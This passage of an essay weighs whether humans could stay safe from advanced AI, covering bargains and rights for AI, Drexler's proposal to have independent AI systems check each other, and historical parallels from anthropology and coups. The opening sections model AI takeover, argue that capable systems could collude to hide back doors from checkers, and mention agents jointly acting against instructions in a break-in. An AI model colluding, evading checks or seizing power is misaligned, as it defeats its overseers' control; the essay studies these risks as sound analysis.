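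Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on. If the food, land and energy that keep a worker alive for a day are worth £20 to the AI, and her day's work is worth £5, it gains nothing by keeping her alive. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more capable AI might solve its energy shortage, for example by inventing fusion power, and so have less reason to compete with people. That would help people only if the AI solved the shortage before it took over the power stations.

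Critics of bargains with AI often say that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023), Grace replies that this is because people can't tell ants what they want or what they would give in return. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or chasing other insects off crops, and people could not get most of this work by force. AI systems and people can talk to each other, so the comparison fails on the most important point.

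Grace concedes that the comparison with ants also fails in the other direction, since ants can do many jobs that people cannot, while humans may eventually have no skill that AI lacks. But a creature with no useful skills can still offer to get out of the way. If ants could understand such a deal, a householder would happily put honey in the garden in return for their leaving the kitchen. Humans could likewise agree not to obstruct an AI's projects in return for being left in peace.

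How much honey the householder would offer depends on how hard it is to get rid of the ants. If a cheap spray killed them all at once, she might not offer any. Human bargaining power would similarly depend on how much damage people could do. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40% from fighting, which leaves 20% to bargain over. They suggest that humans could keep war damaging with an off switch that worked only some of the time, or with a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Losing those chips would hurt AI systems more than people. Anyone who built such a system would have to make sure that it never went off by mistake.

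### The commitment problem

A bargain that suits both sides now may not suit the stronger side later. Salib and Goldstein cite the political scientist James Fearon, whose article *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains how two states can go to war even when both know that a deal would leave them better off than fighting. One reason is the commitment problem, in which a party that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to a bargain that it will later be able to break.

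Suppose humans and AI systems have 100 units of resources to divide in each of two periods. Humans would win a fight with probability 0.8 now, but only 0.2 later. Each side would lose 10 units in a fight, and the winner of a fight now would get everything in both periods.

- If humans fight now, they can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150.
- If they wait, the AI systems could fight in the later period and expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70. They will not accept less than that, so humans can hold at most 30.
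- Even if the AI systems let humans have all 100 now, peace is worth at most 100 + 30 = 130 to humans.

Humans therefore attack, although the fight wastes 20 that the two sides could have shared. The AI systems would rather promise humans everything now and half of the 100 later, because they expect only 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 from a fight now. If they kept that promise, humans would get 150, as much as they expect from fighting. But in the later period, the AI systems can get 70 by fighting and only 50 by keeping their word. Humans foresee this, so they do not believe the promise, even if the AI systems mean it when they make it.

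A rule that reliably guaranteed humans 50 later would make peace acceptable. The AI systems would obey it out of self-interest if breaking it made them lose at least 20, on top of the 10 they would lose in the fight. Fighting would then leave them with no more than the 50 they would get by obeying. Salib and Goldstein think trade could solve the problem, since both sides gain from it and a war would end it. In this example they are right if the trade is worth at least 20 to the AI systems in the later period. The trade would have to be worth more if humans were weaker. If humans were certain to lose and could do no damage, the AI systems could take all 100 without losing anything in the fight, so the trade would have to be worth 50.

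Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no losses and had no use for human work. If the first AI systems that people considered for rights were that strong, they write, "We are dead either way". They also admit that rights could help a moderately powerful AI become that strong, because it could spend its earnings on chips, weapons or political influence.

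They would therefore attach duties to the rights. AI systems would not be allowed to improve their own abilities without human oversight or copy themselves freely, and would have to tell regulators how they used their computing power. Fines would work because an AI with property has something to lose. But a government that could reliably stop AI systems from improving or copying themselves would already have much of the control that this view was supposed to make unnecessary. Bargains might make that control easier to keep, because AI systems would have less reason to resist it.

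### Setting AI systems to check one another

In the later period of the example, humans are too weak to enforce the rule themselves, but other AI systems could enforce it for them if they did not join the one that broke it. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its own goals. He expects AI to consist of many systems that do different jobs. In 2022 he argued again that people could use very capable AI systems without the systems colluding against the people they work for. Salib and Goldstein instead model AI as one player, partly because copies with identical goals might act as one.

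*AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts a chapter of the 2019 report, asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish superintelligence. Drexler's answer depends on giving AI systems different tasks and incentives. Suppose an electricity company has one AI write the software for a power station, then pays for ten others from different developers to look for hidden flaws and rewards any that finds one. If the first AI hides a back door, it needs all ten checkers to keep quiet. If each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that none does is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The company could also plant flaws of its own, so that a checker that found a flaw could not tell whether it was a test.

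The company would need to keep the systems different and separate, but it would not have to trust any single one. Ten copies of one model would be far less useful because they would probably act alike, just as a hundred identical robots would probably all fire on the crowd or all refuse. Drexler makes the strongest claim about "oracles", systems that answer questions and have no aims of their own. He thinks that collusion among them "can readily be avoided", so people could use superintelligent systems to work on AI safety itself.

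Critics reply that twenty AI systems much smarter than people would notice that they could all do better by cooperating, even if they had different goals and people had set up rewards to divide them. Suppose two AI systems each expect to get nothing they want while humans are in charge. If they take over together and toss a coin to decide which one controls the world, each has an even chance of getting everything it wants. Both gain from the agreement unless their aims are exact opposites. They might also trust each other more easily than they trust people, if each could examine how the other reasons and predict whether it would keep its word. People could not offer AI systems the same assurance, so the agreement might exclude people.

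This reply is strongest for systems that have long-term ambitions and can communicate with one another. A system that only checks a design for flaws has no reason to want a chance of ruling the world. AI systems with different aims might also ally with humans against each other, since none would want another to win. Drexler has suggested using limited systems early to plan and build defences that more ambitious systems would later have to overcome. His critics doubt that people would have time to do this before somebody built the ambitious systems.

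The 11% figure also depends on the checkers failing independently, and models trained on much of the same text may miss the same problems. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in, so AI agents can work together against their instructions. But they all came from one company, an arrangement Drexler advises against.

### Peoples who had treaties

History is a reason to doubt that law protects a weaker group when a stronger one wants what the weaker group has. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States and traded with its citizens. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Federal troops still drove most of the Cherokee out in 1838, and thousands died. Conquerors elsewhere often had local allies who helped them break such promises.

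Georgia's settlers, like Salib and Goldstein's energy-short AI, wanted the Cherokee's land more than their trade. They could also take it without endangering their own titles, because the law treated the two peoples differently. Georgia's courts did not let Cherokee testify against white people, but still protected one white farmer's property from another. Hanson's retirees would need a law that AI systems could not weaken for humans while keeping its protection for themselves, so that a court that let one AI system take a person's savings would also put other AI systems' property at risk.

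## What made humans dominant: the evidence from anthropology

By weight, people and their farm animals make up nearly all the mammals on Earth. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that humans account for about 36% of the total, livestock for about 60%, and wild mammals for the remaining 4%. Researchers have offered four main explanations for this dominance: humans are more intelligent as individuals, they have more accumulated knowledge to draw on, they cooperate in larger groups, or they gained control over other creatures and over one another.

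A shepherd with a dog uses all four advantages at once, so successful people are poor evidence for which one made humans dominant. Better evidence comes from people who have one advantage and lack another, such as toddlers too young for school or clever adults stranded without local knowledge.

### Toddlers and apes

Human brains are about three times the size of great apes' brains. The simplest explanation of human success is that a bigger brain makes people better at every kind of thinking. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this against the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that young children are especially good at learning from other people and communicating with them, and that they use these skills to pick up everything else their group knows. Young children should beat apes at all kinds of tasks if the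 first explanation is right, but only at social ones if the second is.

The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans living in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each worked through 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. Ten tasks were about the physical world. In some, the experimenter hid a reward and moved it, and in one the subject had to rake in a reward with a stick. The six social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, using another person's cues to find a reward, and working out what somebody was trying and failing to do.

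Children and chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical trials right, and orangutans got about 59%. Chimpanzees did better than the children at using the stick and at adding quantities. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right, while the chimpanzees and orangutans got between 33% and 36%. The percentages mean little on their own, because a subject could get some trials right by guessing, but the pattern fits the cultural hypothesis much better than the general one.

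The study by Herrmann and colleagues has some weaknesses as evidence about dominance. A human ran every test, and a chimpanzee may find a person's gestures harder to read than another chimpanzee's, although these apes had grown up with human carers. A bigger problem is that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children still had years of brain growth ahead of them. The study therefore showed that humans do not start life with an advantage in every kind of thinking, but not that an adult human without any culture would reason no better than an adult chimpanzee. High scores on such tests do not bring dominance either. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020), ravens match great apes, but they have not come to dominate their habitats.

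Stranded explorers provide a rough test with adults. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. The Yandruwandha gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers then gathered and ground nardoo for themselves but skipped part of the preparation, which probably left in an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills died, while King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

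The anthropologist Joseph Henrich retells the story in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016) summarises the book's thesis that the products of accumulated culture, not the "smartness" of individuals, let humans live almost anywhere and dominate most of the creatures they meet. Grace's comparison of a Stone Age genius with an ordinary American relies on the same thesis. Three men are a tiny sample, but small brains can't explain their failure.

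### Building on what others know

Anthropologists call culture cumulative when people keep adding to what they inherit, until they have things that no one could have invented alone. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* describes how, in 2012, Dean, Kendal and colleagues tested preschool children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys for the beginnings of this. Each group kept the same members and had a puzzle box that gave better rewards for longer sequences of actions. A member who had learned one step could get a better reward by adding another, and the others could watch.

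The longer solutions spread among the children but not among the chimpanzees or the capuchins, according to *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*. The children also imitated, taught and shared a great deal, which Dean and colleagues did not see in the other two species. They concluded that a set of social abilities made cumulative culture possible. Their experiment can't show which ability matters most, because the children had all of them.

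Later work has made the chimpanzees look less limited. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) found that chimpanzees could learn a skill from others after failing to work it out for themselves. The primatologist Christophe Boesch has argued, from more than thirty years of field studies, that some of the techniques wild chimpanzees use to crack nuts and extract honey have built up over time. But *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* points out that he has to infer that history because nobody observed it.

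Chimpanzees seem to be held back partly by their habits. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, researchers trained chimpanzees to get a token out of a box by a laborious method, then had a high-ranking female demonstrate a quicker one. Only a small minority switched. When the researchers made the old method much less efficient, most of those that had watched a skilled individual switched. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) gave 167 American children aged three to five a similar choice, and most who had learned the inefficient method switched after seeing the better one. An animal that changes its methods only when it has to will accumulate improvements very slowly. The difference between the species therefore looks like one of degree, though a small difference of this kind could become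 enormous over thousands of generations.

### Skills and numbers

If people owe their power to accumulated knowledge, a group that loses contact with others might gradually lose some of that power. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models how this could happen.

In his model, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical learner falls short by an amount α. But the learners' results also vary, by an amount β, so a few of them outdo the expert through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those. The average skill *z* changes in each generation by

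Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

The loss, α, comes from imperfect copying. The other term is the gain from having an unusually good performer to copy, which grows with *N* because a larger group is more likely to contain one. The loss and gain are equal when *N* = e^(α/β − 0.577), and the skill decays in groups smaller than that.

Suppose β is 1, and α is 8 for making a fishing net and 5 for making a throwing club. With 4,000 learners, skill at making nets rises by about 0.87 each generation. If the group shrinks to 1,000, it falls by about 0.52. Skill at making clubs rises in both cases, because sustaining it takes only 84 learners, while nets require about 1,675. A shrinking population would therefore lose its most difficult skills while its simple tools kept improving.

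Henrich thought this had happened in Tasmania. People walked there about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off from the Australian mainland between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. People across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and multipronged fishing spears. Henrich writes that the Tasmanians had "lost, or never developed" the missing ones. The clearest loss is bone tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years or so. Fish bones disappear at about the same time, though they may all have come from the stomachs of seals.

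Henrich uses the peoples of Tierra del Fuego to answer the objection that the Tasmanians may have had no use for such things in their climate. The Fuegians lived in a colder place and also ate seals, birds and shellfish. They made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process that used seven different tools. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they had contact with larger groups to the north.

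Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, looked for the same relationship between population size and technology in ten island societies around the time of early European contact. They counted the types of tools each society used to get food from the sea, which ranged from 13 on Malekula to 71 in Hawaii, and coded how complicated the tools were. Islands with small populations had simpler tools. Earlier researchers had studied groups on continents and found no effect, but they could not account for how much contact each group had with others, as Kline and Boyd did. But ten societies is a small sample, and Hawaii had far more people than any of the other nine.

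Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the Tasmanian example. They say that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that the effect disappears in simulations where people copy only their parents or only the most common behaviour. They also doubt that a group with fewer good net-makers would give up nets, because its members could practise more or accept a smaller catch when they had fewer people to feed.

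Their objection about Tasmania is harder to answer. The only things the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making are bone points, which were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes, which are surely harder to learn. If so, they kept difficult skills and dropped an easy one, the opposite of what the model predicts.

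In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied that the original paper had already dealt with learning from parents. If people copy the best performer only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by *p*. Skills then rise or fall more slowly, but the break-even group size stays the same as long as *p* is above zero. The equation generously assumes that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average. If they did lose some, the group would have to be larger to break even. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues cite evidence that people in small societies learn first from their parents and then from others who do better, such as great hunters among the Aka of Central Africa. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it.

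The two sides also disagree about comparisons between societies. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other cause, and only two supported the theory. Henrich and colleagues object that most of the others counted the people in each group, when the theory concerns everyone who shares knowledge. A band of 200 that often meets its neighbours may be learning from thousands. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders could attribute almost any failure to contacts that nobody measured.

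Whether population size predicts the complexity of toolkits seems to depend on how people live. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard and colleagues, 2013) studied 40 groups that farmed or otherwise produced their food, and found that population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of tool parts. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running short of food predicts toolkits better than population size does, according to *Expanding the causal menu* (2024). Experimental results are also mixed. Henrich and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger groups built up more skill. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), however, people folding paper planes improved over the generations when they could learn from one earlier plane-maker, but not from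 two or four, perhaps because there was too much to remember.

Popular books often use Tasmania to support the cultural account, but it is therefore weak evidence, and the account doesn't depend on it. Vaesen and colleagues doubt that population size explains why toolkits grow and shrink, but not that people get most of their skills from other people.

### Cooperation among strangers

Chimpanzees hunt and patrol only with members of their own community, which seldom has more than about 150 members. In *Sapiens*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that humans rule the world because they alone can cooperate flexibly with any number of strangers. He attributes this ability to shared fictions such as gods, nations and money. Two people who have never met can fight in the same army because both believe in the same country.

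This describes large societies well, but it does not explain why people act on such beliefs when cheating would benefit them. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson offered an answer in *Not by Genes Alone* (2005). Groups have different customs, and these differences last because people copy their neighbours and punish those who break the rules. Groups whose customs support cooperation tend to win wars and attract migrants and imitators. Cooperative customs spread this way even if they put the individuals who follow them at some disadvantage.

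The Turkana, herders in Kenya who had no central government, raided other peoples for cattle, often in parties of several hundred men. Sarah Mathew and Boyd reported in 2011 that most of the men in such a party were neither kin nor close neighbours, and that a man who deserted or showed cowardice risked a beating from others of his age. A man will go on the raid if the threatened beating is worse for him than the danger of raiding. Once nearly everyone goes, hardly anyone has to be beaten, so the others can keep up the threat with little effort.

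Punishment can sustain a harmful custom as well as a useful one, as Boyd and Richerson showed in a 1992 model. They therefore need competition between groups to explain why useful customs won, and that competition is slow. With Joseph Soltis, they used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate that a custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through one group replacing another. That is fast enough to help explain the growth of large societies since the last ice age, but too slow to explain most of what has happened since 1800.

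The psychologist Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, looks for the source of cooperation in small groups. He thinks humans evolved "shared intentionality", the ability to form a joint goal and plan with another person and to know that the other person has them too. In one experiment from his laboratory, one child in each pair of three-year-olds ended up with more rewards than the other. That child usually evened up the shares if the two had pulled in the rewards together, but did so less often if the rewards had simply been lying there. Chimpanzees shared no more after working together than they did otherwise.

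*Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* (2023) objects that the benefits of cooperation today cannot explain why humans evolved a taste for it and chimpanzees did not, since natural selection doesn't favor traits for their future benefits. This is a problem for any account of how cooperation began, but less so for the claim that cooperation made people powerful once they had it.

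This explanation is hard to separate from the cultural one. A Turkana boy learns the rules of a raid from older men, just as he learns from them how to handle cattle, and they have to be willing to teach him.

### How groups restrain their strongest members

A group that cooperates well may still be dominated by one member. Among chimpanzees, the top male usually gets much of the food and many of the matings. Most of the mobile hunter-gatherers anthropologists have studied have no such figure. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that hunter-gatherers want to dominate one another as much as other apes do, but that the rest of the band unites to stop anyone who tries. He calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the weaker majority dominates the few strong members.

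Boehm collected reports of how foragers deal with a man who tries to dominate the group. They start by mocking him or ignoring his orders. If that fails, they may move camp without him, and as a last resort they kill him. Among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, hunters traditionally insult the meat when a man brings in a large animal, so that he doesn't start to think of himself as a chief. The anthropologist Richard Lee also recorded how a Ju/'hoansi community killed a man named /Twi, who had already killed other people. They ambushed him in daylight, and the men shot him with poisoned arrows until, in one witness's words, "he looked like a porcupine". After he died, the women joined the men in stabbing the body with spears, so that everyone shared the responsibility.

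Weapons help explain why this works. A man with a poisoned arrow can kill a much stronger man, and can wait until his target is asleep. Language explains more, because it lets conspirators find out who agrees with them before anyone takes a risk.

These cases come from recent foragers, who may not live as people did 100,000 years ago. Some foragers also let powerful men rule. On the Pacific coast of North America, peoples who lived largely on salmon had hereditary chiefs and slaves. Stored food may explain this, since a chief who controls it can feed his own supporters. Boehm's evidence shows that ordinary people can restrain a would-be ruler, but not that they usually do.

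In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), the primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that humans evolved to be calmer because bands kept killing their most violent men over some 300,000 years, so those men left fewer children. He calls this self-domestication. In his account, it reduced reactive aggression, which is losing one's temper, and people can now sit peacefully beside strangers on a crowded plane, which chimpanzees could not do. But people have remained very good at proactive aggression, which is planned, and he thinks this is because bands used planned killing to get rid of bullies.

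Wrangham points to physical evidence that modern humans have shorter faces and smaller brows than their ancestors, just as dogs have shorter faces than wolves. He also relies on a Russian experiment, begun in 1959, in which breeders selected foxes only for tameness and reported that floppy ears and patchy coats appeared as well. In 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that the foxes came from Canadian fur farms, where some of these features already existed. That weakens the case for inferring domestication from skull shape. Researchers also cannot count prehistoric executions, so Wrangham's account remains plausible, with some support.

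### Breeding, fences and dependence

People have controlled other animals far more completely than they have ever controlled each other. A farmer can lead a bull by a ring in its nose even though the bull may weigh more than ten times as much as he does. This is possible partly because earlier farmers slaughtered dangerous bulls and bred from quiet ones. Farmers manage much of the remaining aggression with fences and castration.

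After enough generations, domesticated animals come to depend on the people who keep them. Wild sheep shed their wool, but a Merino's keeps growing. In 2004 New Zealand farmers caught a Merino, later named Shrek, that had avoided shearing for about six years by hiding in caves. His fleece weighed 27 kilograms. A Merino can escape from the farm, but in the long run it does badly without a shearer.

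This control has limits. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large plant-eating mammal that people might have domesticated, of which they domesticated only 14. People have trained individual zebras to pull carriages but never bred a tame kind. Diamond thinks that most of the other species had a drawback that ruled them out, such as a bad temper, slow growth or a refusal to breed in captivity. Others give more weight to chance and to whether people needed the animal. On either view, human intelligence did not let people domesticate any animal they liked.

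Farmers could also pass on what they learned, an advantage over their animals that owed little to strength or cleverness. A farmer who mends a weak place in a fence can tell his neighbours and his children about it, but a cow that finds one can't tell the cows on the next farm. Over a few thousand years, farmers improved their methods, while cows never developed any. Because control of animals depended on culture and cooperation, it can hardly be a rival explanation of how people first became powerful.

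The dates support this. People had reached Australia at least 45,000 years ago and had settled widely in the Americas by about 14,000 years ago, but they began herding sheep and goats only about 11,000 years ago. So they spread across most of the world with no domestic animals except dogs. They were already dangerous to other species. Many of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas died out in the millennia after people arrived, though researchers still argue over how much the climate contributed. Domestication accounts for the size of the lead, since cattle and pigs make up most of the 60% in Bar-On and colleagues' estimate.

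### What the evidence settles

Individual intelligence was not enough to make humans dominant. Burke and Wills were as intelligent as the Yandruwandha, but they died in a place where the Yandruwandha knew how to find food. Some intelligence was probably necessary, because chimpanzees have lived beside people for a very long time without taking up farming. The evidence is stronger for accumulated culture and cooperation, though nobody has managed to rank the two. Their effects may not be separable, because groups that cooperate pass on more knowledge, and knowledge of things like farming feeds larger groups. Control within groups may have made large-scale cooperation possible by stopping bullies and cheats, but the evidence from before written history is thin.

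AI systems trained on human writing have already inherited a large part of human culture, and groups of them can coordinate, but the implications are mostly guesswork. The second species argument would need little more than a more intelligent machine if individual intelligence had made humans dominant, but that explanation has the weakest support. On the cultural account, as in Grace's argument, an AI system's power depends on the human knowledge it can use. AI systems often lack the kind of practical knowledge that Burke and Wills lacked, and nobody knows whether they will add new knowledge faster than people do. The cooperative account supports Aguirre's concern about large groups of AI systems only if those groups keep cooperating. Copies of one model might do so without punishments like the beatings that kept Turkana raiders in line, or they might need something similar, and we can't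 tell which from human history. Developers can select among models much faster than farmers could breed cattle, but AI systems can read about the methods and tell each other about their weaknesses, so we can only guess whether anything like domestication would work on them. Boehm's foragers are the most encouraging precedent for people, because they restrained stronger individuals by acting together. But they could usually see who the bully was, and he usually had few allies.

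## How far rulers kept control of armies, allies and slave soldiers

Boehm's foragers could stop a bully because nearly every man in the band had the same weapons he had. Rulers with standing armies gave up that safeguard by arming and training a few people far better than everyone else, then relied on those people to keep obeying. A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites research in which coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. People who let AI agents guard a computer network or fly an army's drones have a similar problem.

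### When a subordinate obeys

Suppose a colonel is deciding whether to join a revolt. It succeeds with probability *p*, which brings him a prize worth *V*. If it fails, he pays a penalty *L*. Staying loyal brings him a reward *w*. A colonel who cares only about these payoffs obeys as long as

*w* ≥ *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Suppose a successful revolt is worth 100 to the colonel (*V*) and the penalty for a failed one is 50 (*L*). If the chance of success (*p*) is 0.1, revolt is worth 10 − 45 = −35 to him, and he will obey even without a reward. If *p* is 0.5, revolt is worth 50 − 25 = 25, and the ruler has to make loyalty worth at least that much. Harsher punishment helps least when a revolt is most likely to succeed. Doubling the penalty to 100 reduces the value of revolt from 25 to 0 if *p* is 0.5, but only from 85 to 80 if *p* is 0.9.

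His chance of success depends mostly on the other colonels. Suppose the army has ten regiments and a revolt needs six, so a colonel who rises needs at least five of the other nine to join him. If he thinks each has an independent 30% chance of joining, his chance of success is about 0.1. If he thinks each has a 50% chance, it is exactly 0.5. A rumour that moved his guess from 30% to 50% would therefore raise the value of revolt from −35 to 25, even though his pay, his weapons and the punishment had not changed. If six colonels could meet in secret and trust one another, each could be almost certain of winning. A ruler whom every officer dislikes may therefore be safe for years, as long as each officer doubts that enough others would join a revolt.

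Drawing on interviews with participants in coups and attempted coups in Ghana, Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most officers want above all to avoid a battle inside the army and to finish on the winning side. Each therefore tries to do what he expects the others to do. Plotters hurry to a radio station to announce that they have won, because the claim becomes true if enough soldiers believe it. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* opens with a similar point, quoted from another source, that plotters who have coordinated widely enough beforehand may not need to move any troops. In Moscow in August 1991, plotters had tanks in the streets but could not make their victory look certain. The evening news showed Boris Yeltsin standing on one of the tanks to denounce them, and the coup collapsed within three days.

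### Why an outside enemy can keep an army loyal

The usual version of the guardianship dilemma implies that a ruler is in most danger from his army when a foreign enemy forces him to strengthen it. McMahon and Slantchev think this overlooks the fact that a general who seizes power then has to fight the same enemy.

In their model, a ruler chooses a general and gives him an army. The general decides whether to attempt a coup, and whoever holds power afterwards faces the enemy with that army. Ruling is worth 1, a loyal general's position is worth *b*, and losing to anyone is worth 0. An attempted coup costs the general *c* whether or not it works. Let *S* be the army's strength, which combines its resources with the general's competence, let the palace guard's strength be 1, and let the enemy's be *T*. The coup succeeds with probability *S*/(*S* + 1), and the army beats the enemy with probability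 *S*/(*S* + *T*). The general stays loyal if

*b* × *S*/(*S* + *T*) ≥ *S*/(*S* + 1) × *S*/(*S* + *T*) − *c*

Suppose the army is four times as strong as the palace guard, *b* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.2. With no enemy, a coup is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the general, more than the 0.4 he gets from loyalty, so he attempts one. If the enemy is three times as strong as the army, he has only a one-in-four chance of surviving the war. A coup is then worth 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 = 0, while loyalty is worth 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, so he stays loyal. By attempting a coup he would lose *c* at once, but he would enjoy the prize only if he then won the war. In this example, an enemy exactly as strong as the army is just enough to keep him loyal.

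In McMahon and Slantchev's model, coups never happen if the ruler knows how strong the enemy is. The ruler picks the most competent general available, from a group that does well under the regime. If an army large enough for the war would also be disloyal, the ruler keeps it smaller and accepts a greater risk of defeat. Coups happen when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who wrongly expects a strong enemy pays for a strong army, and the general, who knows the enemy is weak, uses it to seize power. McMahon and Slantchev therefore blame coups more on uncertainty about threats than on the threats themselves.

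McMahon and Slantchev cite statistical studies which found that coups are less likely when a country is at war or in a crisis. This fits the model, but the researchers who did those studies explained it in other ways, for example that a busy army has fewer chances to plot. Outside enemies do not guarantee loyalty. Malian soldiers overthrew their president in March 2012 during a Tuareg rebellion, and Syria had eight successful coups between 1950 and 1970, although it was hostile to Israel throughout.

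The model also leaves out the general's option to join the enemy. An officer who can change sides has much less to fear from an invasion, and a strong invader may tempt him to be disloyal.

### Slave soldiers and rival forces

Some rulers tried to make their armies as much like tools as possible by choosing soldiers who had nobody else to be loyal to. From the ninth century, Muslim rulers bought large numbers of boys from beyond their borders and trained them as soldiers, called mamluks, from an Arabic word for "owned". They expected a boy with no land or relatives nearby to obey only his master.

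Using slave soldiers does not seem to have made rulers safer. In *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, Blaydes and Chaney (2013) compared how long monarchs reigned in Western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500. Reigns were similar in length in the eighth century, but Christian kings then came to outlast Muslim sultans by a growing margin. Blaydes and Chaney argue that European kings became more secure because they raised their armies through landowners, who could bargain in return and so put limits on the king. Sultans with imported soldiers had little need of local landowners, so landowners never gained the same hold over them.

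The comparison has serious limits. The two regions differed in much besides their armies, including their rules of succession and their exposure to the Mongols, so soldiers may explain only part of the gap. Historians also dispute whether "feudalism" was ever a single system, a problem Broadstreet's *Feudalism as a contested concept* raises in discussing the paper. And a long reign doesn't prove control, since a king may last by giving his lords whatever they want. Even so, the finding fits Kulveit and colleagues' claim that rulers bargain less with people whose service they don't need. It also suggests that a ruler who stops depending on his subjects may only come to depend on a smaller, better-armed group instead.

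Modern rulers more often set one armed force against another. A president who distrusts the army may create a presidential guard or a militarised police force outside its chain of command, which political scientists call counterbalancing. De Bruin (2018) tested whether this works in *Preventing Coups d’état*, using new records of countries' security forces over time and sixteen case studies. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed where rulers had such forces, mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist the coup, and less because the different forces found it harder to coordinate. Officers of a presidential guard, for example, would probably lose their posts under a new regime, so their prize from a successful coup, as the obedience condition counts it, is negative.

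*Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021) describes the records, which cover 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. They also show the risks of counterbalancing the army with rival forces. In her 2020 book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin reports that creating a rival force can provoke the army into attempting a coup, and that resistance to a coup can turn it into a civil war. A reviewer for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, wrote that his own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, and that he wanted to see whether De Bruin's results held up with other measures of it. Cause is hard to establish because rulers who already expect a coup have the most reason to create a rival force, which would make these forces look less useful than they are.

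### The mamluks, the Janissaries and the Bengal Army

By 1249 the sultan of Egypt, as-Salih Ayyub, had built his mamluk corps to an unprecedented size. His mamluks were mostly Turks from north of the Black Sea. Slave traders usually sold them as boys of eight to ten, according to Johnston's *The Mamluk Revolution, 1250*, and in training the boys took on a new identity and forgot their home languages. As-Salih died that November, while a French crusade under Louis IX was invading Egypt. The mamluks fought on, and the Egyptians captured Louis in April 1250. Within a month the mamluks killed as-Salih's son and heir, Turanshah, who had begun giving important posts to his own followers.

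The mamluks had learned loyalty to the man who bought them and to one another, but his heir could not inherit that loyalty. They moved against Turanshah only after defeating the invader, as McMahon and Slantchev's model would predict, though his favouritism may explain the timing just as well. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517. Blaydes describes how they held most of the farmland collectively and gave individuals only temporary, revocable grants. Each mamluk therefore still depended on the others for his income, even after they no longer depended on a master.

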